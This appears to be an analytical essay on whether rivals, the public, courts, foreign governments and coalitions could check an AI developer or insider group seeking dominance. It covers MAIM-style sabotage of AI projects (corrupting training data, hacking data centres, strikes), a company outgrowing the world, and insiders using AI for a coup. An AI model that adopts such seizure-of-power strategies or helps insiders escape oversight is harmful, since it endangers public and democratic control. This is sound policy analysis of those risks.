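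When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, everyone else can use the model and the company can never take it back. This hurts the leading developer most when the company releasing the model is close behind. In July 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3 reached roughly the level of the best American models.

Kimi K3 helped set off a public dispute among American companies that ran into August. Axios followed it leader by leader:

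| Leader | Position |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body, under federal oversight, should test models before release |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Open models help American developers and defenders against hacking |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Safety tests should be mandatory, with tighter controls on chips and distillation, but no blanket ban on open models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access protects people from a future that a handful of companies and governments control |
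| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Open models deserve support, and the government should have the tools to slow development |

Zuckerberg's argument comes closest to balancing in the strict sense, because it explicitly aims to stop a few organisations from dominating. Huang had a similar fear of gatekeepers. Both also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and it does better with thousands of customers than with a few large ones that design their own chips. Meta had less to lose from free models than companies that make their money by selling access to theirs. A strong free model reduces the leader's advantage just as much whether a competitor releases it to make money or on principle.

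The arguments for open models were stronger than the companies' commitments to them. Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support of open models, but Google and OpenAI continued to sell closed ones. A company can support open models in general while keeping its own best model secret. Amodei also had a reasonable worry that the same release that weakens a would-be ruler might give a terrorist or a criminal a tool that nobody can recall. If Washington restricted open models for that reason, the public would be safer from small groups but more exposed to the leading developer.

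### What others did when Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic provided an early, small-scale example of exclusive access in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, said the model was too good at hacking to release publicly, and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

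Several of those partners compete with Anthropic. They could have complained to a competition authority or campaigned for a public release, but they accepted the offer. That was sensible, because they needed to repair their software before someone else built a similar model. Their acceptance also resembles bandwagoning, or at least shows how easily a leader can turn potential opponents into customers by choosing who gets access.

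A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive security work, and gave access only to vetted users. The first effect of rivalry was therefore a second restricted model. Anthropic was no longer the only supplier, but the public still had no access to either model.

American officials treated Mythos mainly as a security threat. Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to discuss it. Nobody in government treated Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos as the problem. ABC News reports that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models later in the year, so it could block a particular model when it chose to.

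Mythos is only one case, and an easy one for Anthropic, which announced the model, explained why it was holding the model back and later sold a restricted version. Insiders who wanted to misuse an internal model would presumably do none of this. Still, the case suggests that others will accept a restriction quite calmly if the developer offers a good safety reason and gives them access.

### Why competitors might cooperate with the leader

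A company that is falling behind can gain more from access to the leader than from opposing it. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic pulled far ahead, they would lose some sales of their own models but gain on their shares and cloud contracts. Such suppliers have the least reason to refuse to serve the leader, even though refusing would harm it more than almost any other competitor could.

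Developers might also agree among themselves to slow down. There are good safety reasons for such an agreement, but its effect on the leader depends on who joins. Suppose two developers are six months apart. If only the leader pauses for three months, the gap falls to three months. If both pause, they are still six months apart, and the leader has had three more months to use the systems it already has. A slowdown that everyone joins therefore doesn't reduce one company's lead unless it also restricts internal use.

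Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer is that they expect it to bankrupt smaller competitors instead, because large companies can afford testing and paperwork that small ones can't. Strict rules therefore sometimes protect whoever is already ahead. Amodei and Altman may still have been sincere, and Altman wants the government to decide whether to slow down. But an outsider can't distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement by the companies' statements alone.

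After the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of the company, as did several technology trade associations. They had a common interest in limiting what the government could do to a supplier. Developers might defend a rival against the state because they fear the precedent more than they fear the rival.

Competitors are likely to keep trying to catch up with a leading developer because that is how they make money, but they are much less likely to oppose it deliberately. Open models are only months behind the best models on sale, so competitors can catch up fairly quickly, but this can't stop insiders at the leading developer from using their lead in the meantime.

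### What the public wants and what it can stop

Public opinion has favoured restraint for some time. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Both surveys came before the AI hacking incidents of 2026, which are unlikely to have reduced public concern.

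Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, however, and people who want rules for AI may still vote on prices or immigration. Both surveys also asked about AI in general, and people can dislike AI without caring which company is ahead. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has no special reason to watch whether a chief executive is keeping a model secret. Polls like these are good evidence that a politician who acted against a leading developer would find plenty of support, but much weaker evidence about whether the public would demand it.

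The most ambitious attempt to use the courts began on 12 November 2026, when nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

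The lawsuit's big advantage over an antitrust case is that the plaintiffs don't have to show that anyone monopolised a market. They want the court to stop something dangerous before it happens, and a judge can grant a temporary order in weeks if they are likely to win and the harm can't wait. But asking a judge to halt one of the country's largest industries on the basis of forecasts is asking a lot. Without a temporary order, the case could take years, as the cases against Google did. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs also have to show that they have lost money or property.

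The suit is a response to the danger of the technology rather than to one company's power. It names five companies, so a victory would stop the leader and its competitors together and leave their ranking unchanged. A victory could still stop insiders who needed a stronger model for their plan, but those who already had a strong enough model could carry on unless the court order also covered its use.

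Local opposition has produced quicker results. By March 2025, residents and officials had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes. They mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills, which have nothing to do with coups, but a developer that can't build a data centre still has less computing power. Trump evidently took this opposition seriously, because his September posts attacked a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". A council can refuse a permit within months, but it has little power over a data centre that is already running, and a company can usually apply in another county.

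Elections are the public's strongest tool, but they are also the slowest. The Associated Press described AI as a political liability in September, less than two months before the midterm elections, so politicians had some reason to sound more careful. That may partly explain Trump's softer tone, although the hacks and the executives' warnings explain it equally well. The industry also funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A voter who wanted to restrain AI companies could therefore be choosing between candidates helped by different AI companies.

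The next federal elections after the midterms are in November 2028. If insiders started in December 2026 and needed a year, they would finish eleven months before voters could respond. Public anger can work faster by frightening officials already in office, as when members of Congress demanded action within days of Jacob Coxon's posts. But this requires officials who are still willing to listen to the public, and the developer's insiders would have spent the same months trying to gain influence over them.

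## Whether foreign governments would act

Insiders who had won over their own government, or moved too fast for it to stop them, would still have to deal with other countries. A foreign government can't arrest an American chief executive or seize a data centre in Texas. But American courts can't delay its response, and it gains much less than the United States does from an American company's success.

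Judging by history, states rarely form alliances against a leading power that mostly sells things. But one foreign government might be enough to counter an AI developer if AI projects are easy to wreck.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI projects are easy to wreck, and that this will keep any one country from using AI to dominate the rest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's AI chief. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War.

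Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country got far ahead in AI, its rivals would have good reason to stop it before it built a superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything). The country could use the superintelligence to impose its will on the others, or lose control of it and possibly endanger everyone. Any country can foresee this, so it should expect others to disable a project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

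A rival would probably begin by spying on the developer's staff. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training results are hard to predict, so the developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. If secret methods failed, the rival could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, destroy the data centre with missiles. Burying a data centre wouldn't help much, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. Construction would also take three to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

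If this is right, a single determined rival can effectively oppose a dominant developer without a coalition. Buck-passing would still occur, because China and Russia would each prefer that the other risk American retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable without deliberate effort. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar agreement in which countries don't fortify their AI projects, and they want large data centres built far from cities in case the centres are attacked. Countries would also state how they would respond to particular actions, and allow inspections so that rivals could distinguish a dangerous project from one that merely serves customers.

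### Would China carry out the threat?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The paper treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
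|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear weapons might deter even a country with superintelligence |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Governments will take great risks to stay independent | China may fear a nuclear war |
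| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world | Politicians may see compromise as weakness |

Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that threats or attacks slow American AI by six months or more. Foreign sabotage would then be a serious obstacle to insiders, but too unlikely for everyone else to rely on. A delay also wouldn't by itself defeat the insiders, because after losing a training run they could still use the models they already had, unless the attack also disabled their data centres.

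To act, China would have to recognize the danger in time, and Delaney expects its spies to follow American developers closely. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so the government could have accurate reports and still draw the wrong conclusion. China may also find out too late if progress is very fast. If progress is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave China enough time to act.

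China would also have to decide when to act. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually without ever crossing an obvious line. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever did. China could also begin with small attacks, which would show the Americans roughly where the line was. This reply seems stronger when the leading developer is a government that watches for such signals than when it is a company, whose managers might mistake a small attack for ordinary hacking.

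The bigger difficulty is that the most plausible attacks are probably the weakest. Countries hack each other constantly, so China could interfere with a training run at little risk, but the developer might recover in weeks. Missile strikes on American data centres would do far more damage and could start a nuclear war. Delaney's second claim requires an attack that sets the developer back six months at a risk China will accept.

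China might decide to copy the leading developer's models instead of attacking. It doesn't need to attack if it can steal the models or reproduce them quickly. Copying them would also end insiders' exclusive access, but China has fewer chips and might be unable to compete even with the same model.

### Why a race could lead to war

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about the danger from the opposite starting point. A congressional commission had recently recommended that the United States fund something like a Manhattan Project for AI, and supporters assumed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited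 attack to stop it.

Better security would make it harder for China to spy on an American project, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Without that security, China could keep up by spying, and the United States would gain little from racing. An American project would avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if China thought it might win the race itself. If rivals don't understand the stakes, the United States has nobody to race against. Katzke and Futerman think a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. And a race close enough for China to think it might win would leave no time for safety.

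They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Their illustrative numbers give each country these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. If that were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were above 10, racing would always be better.

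Racing alone has a low payoff in this argument partly because Katzke and Futerman think a victorious country would lose its democracy. The few people who controlled its superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A coup would be terrible for the country, but those few people might welcome it. They could therefore value racing alone at more than 10 even though it is worth 2 to their country, and they would then have no reason to obey an agreement that suited both countries.

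### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Rivals would have less reason to attack if they believed that the leader wouldn't use its AI against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals of this. They claim only that governments should consider this approach alongside other ways to avoid a war, not that it is the best one.

Other governments may find it hard to trust a promise the United States makes today, because it would have to hold after the United States has become much stronger. A country that breaks its word ordinarily loses trade and allies, but one that could dominate the world might not care. Governments and their aims also change. China might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how so much power might change the current one.

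A sacrifice by the United States would also do little to reassure its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and could give up 10 to reassure them. A government that planned to dominate would gladly give up 10 to be left alone until it was ready, so rivals couldn't infer its plans from the sacrifice. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a government would forfeit if it broke its promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the 100 at stake, and nobody has much experience with such arrangements.

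A more ambitious approach would make domination impossible. Developers could train their AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or leave out the abilities needed to do so. Training can't yet guarantee either result. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, and that the current systems wouldn't help build successors that lacked them.

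Rivals are easier to reassure if they are uncertain to begin with. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 50% chance that it would use its position to destroy China's independence. The overall danger is then 12.5%. If China considered a preventive war worthwhile above 10%, lowering the last probability to 25% would reduce the danger to about 6% and avert the war. Several imperfect measures might therefore be enough together, even if none would satisfy a government that was certain the worst would happen.

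### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They held the first in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced this in China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

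The September agreement left out details that would make the channel useful in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though the two governments agreed to speed up work on communicating in a military crisis. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the new dialogue was under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

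Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). Bessent said the next day they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention the military pledge. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

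Meanwhile, the United States was trying to keep China behind. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne.

None of these agreements limits how far ahead a developer may get, so they aren't balancing in the strict sense. The chip restrictions do count as balancing, but they target China and help the American companies whose insiders might be the problem. The talks could still matter if they gave officials a quick and trusted way to raise an alarm, but they were slow to start. About four months passed between the May summit and the first dialogue, as long as the shortest window in the timing test.

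### How a coalition could outgrow the leader

Foreign governments might restrain a leader without attacking it if their economies together could grow faster than the leader's alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines when this would work, leaving out military action and comparing only economic strength.

For a long time, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this, because a country could use its output to make more AI and robots, which would be additional workers and would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In Davidson's simple version, output at time *t* is

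*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is the same for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast.

The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If every other country traded freely with the others but not with the United States, they would form a single economy with the remaining 75%. Setting world output at 100 to begin with, the formula gives:

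| When the bloc's output has grown | Bloc's output | US output | US share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 2-fold | 150 | 30 | 17% |
| 10-fold | 750 | 36 | 5% |
| 100-fold | 7,500 | 37 | 0.5% |

The United States grows throughout but still becomes economically irrelevant. The formula can't hold forever, since it eventually gives infinite output, but it shows how much a difference in size matters once growth leads to faster growth.

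The same process favours a leader that starts with more than half of world output. A country with 60% would have about 86% by the time its own output had grown tenfold. Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% if it led in AI. Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would rise from 25% to about 73%, close to Davidson's 70%.

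A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on other countries at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would struggle without machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. It might also avoid most of the loss by reducing its trade gradually.

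Copying is a much bigger problem for the leader. Other countries can adopt its technology without inventing it themselves, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. Davidson notes that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German factory might use American AI to learn how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to stop many of these sales against the wishes of its companies.

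Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would make such an effort, but thinks a small group that had seized the country might. The group would be more eager to dominate, and could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The diffusion that protects other countries from an ordinary leading country could therefore fail when insiders have taken that country over.

### Where the middle powers would stand

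The outcome could depend on countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are rich but can't match the United States or China. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, according to Forethought. Together they could outgrow everyone else, but if the allies sided with the other countries, the United States would be left with 25% of world output.

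Some people want middle powers to combine for their own protection. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to act together and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI. Such a group could share the cost of a frontier model so that its members didn't depend on an American or Chinese one. It could also threaten to withhold things developers need, such as ASML's machines, advanced chips from Taiwan and memory chips from South Korea.

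A more ambitious proposal is an international consortium to lead AI development, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a variant of a strategy they reject, in which a single project seeks a monopoly on advanced AI. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in a consortium than in a national project. A consortium would also need its own insiders.

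The main arguments against relying on middle powers are that they have too little money and leverage. Anthropic's deals for computing power alone come to about $500 billion, more than most of these countries could raise for AI. ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts, so Washington has some control over where they go. Several middle powers rely on American troops for their defence. A ban on chip exports would still leave a developer with the chips it already had.

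Each middle power would also have a reason to make a separate deal with the leader, as great powers often did with Britain. One danger in accepting, which Davidson describes, is that the leader's bloc could later turn on some of its own members. If 51 of 100 equal members can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A country that helped the leader against the rest of the world might be in the next group to lose. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, but that would do little to reassure the leader's partners if insiders had just overthrown its democracy.

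### Why a coalition would have to keep secrets too

A coalition with 75% of the world's output wouldn't necessarily pull ahead of the leader, because the leader can also copy. Kokotajlo noted that the coalition would therefore have to keep its inventions from the leader.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coalition makes 75 useful discoveries a year and the leader makes 25.

| | Discoveries the leader can use | Discoveries the coalition can use |
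|---|---|---|
| Both share | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader keeps secrets | 100 | 75 |
| Both keep secrets | 25 | 75 |

If the coalition publishes everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader ends up with more ideas than the coalition despite producing only a quarter of them. The coalition benefits from its size only if it also keeps its ideas secret. It must restrict sales to the leader too, because a leader that can buy the coalition's best machines gets much of the benefit of membership.

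This makes the coalition harder to hold together. Its members would have to give up sales to what is probably the world's richest customer and stop their scientists from publishing freely. A single member could also undo much of what the coalition achieved. If a country responsible for 15 of the 75 discoveries secretly sold them to the leader, the leader would have 40 instead of 25.

### Could a company outgrow the world?

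Davidson also considers whether one company could do this without a country behind it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking. But it would also need factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth of those.

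No company could buy more physical capital than everyone else combined has. It would have to build machines that make more machines, and do it before a competitor caught up. Davidson supposes that the company obtains $1 trillion worth of physical capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine doublings, more than everyone else's combined.

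The calculation is very sensitive to the doubling time. If capital doubled every six weeks, the company would reach only about $90 trillion in nine months. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could match people at almost everything. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

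Davidson called the company case unlikely for this reason, and because the company would have to keep its monopoly and persuade its government not to interfere. The government would have strong reasons to interfere, since factories on that scale could make weapons. Davidson later added that the case was more plausible than the original calculation implied. The company might begin building only after its AI had rapidly improved itself, and such AI might get machines to reproduce much faster.

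Even with monthly doubling, outsiders would have some time to act. After the 24 weeks that an emergency response takes in the timing test, the company would have about $46 trillion of capital, roughly a tenth of the total. Its factories would be hard to hide, and foreign governments could still refuse to sell it land, metals and machine parts. If they waited until the company had as much capital as everyone else, they would lose most of their bargaining power.

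### When the threat is a few insiders

Most of these arguments treat the leader as a country with a single will. Delaney states this assumption openly and acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. The assumption could be badly wrong if a few insiders had taken control of a company's AI without their government knowing.

Foreign governments might be unable to tell whether a company or its government directs the company's AI, since satellites can't show them. They may also assume that the two are closely connected when they aren't. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's ability as part of American power. By 2026 they had more reason to do so, since American companies were selling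 AI to the Pentagon.

A successful attack on a data centre would stop either a government or insiders, but the *threat* of an attack may deter insiders much less, because a war would mostly hurt other people. A president has to think about what a war would do to American cities. Insiders who expected to end up ruling the country, or to go to prison if they failed, might accept a much higher risk of war. The threat could still alarm the home government into restraining them, unless they had already captured that government.

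Foreign pressure might even make the insiders stronger. If China threatened an American developer, the US government would probably try to protect it with more secrecy and tighter security. Katzke and Futerman warn that strict protection against spies tends to centralise a project, and that speed and secrecy leave little room for public oversight. Fewer employees would then see what the strongest models were doing, and anyone who told an outsider about it could look like a traitor. Executives could also ask for more chips and fewer rules to stay ahead of China.

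This danger is plausible but not an established pattern, and foreign pressure could also have the opposite effect. American officials might look more closely at a company that was about to draw the country into a war. The result would probably depend on what foreigners demanded. Americans would have good reason to defend the company if the demand was that the United States fall behind, but many would agree if it was only that no small group have sole control of the company's models.

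Insiders would also undermine any reassurance their government had given. Patell and Guest worry that a government's aims may change after it promises restraint, and a coup would be an extreme case of such a change. Even if China trusted an American president completely, it would have to allow for the chance that someone else would soon control American AI.

A foreign intelligence service might discover the insiders' plan before their own government did, just as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb before Truman did. It could pass a warning through the new incident channel, but if the warning came from China, American officials might well suspect an attempt to cripple a leading American company. They would be more likely to act on a warning they could check themselves, such as the location of an undeclared data centre or the name of an employee who knew about the plan.

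Some safeguards could both restrain insiders and reassure foreigners. For instance, a model trained to refuse to help overthrow any government would protect Americans as well as people in other countries, provided the company's leaders couldn't secretly retrain it.
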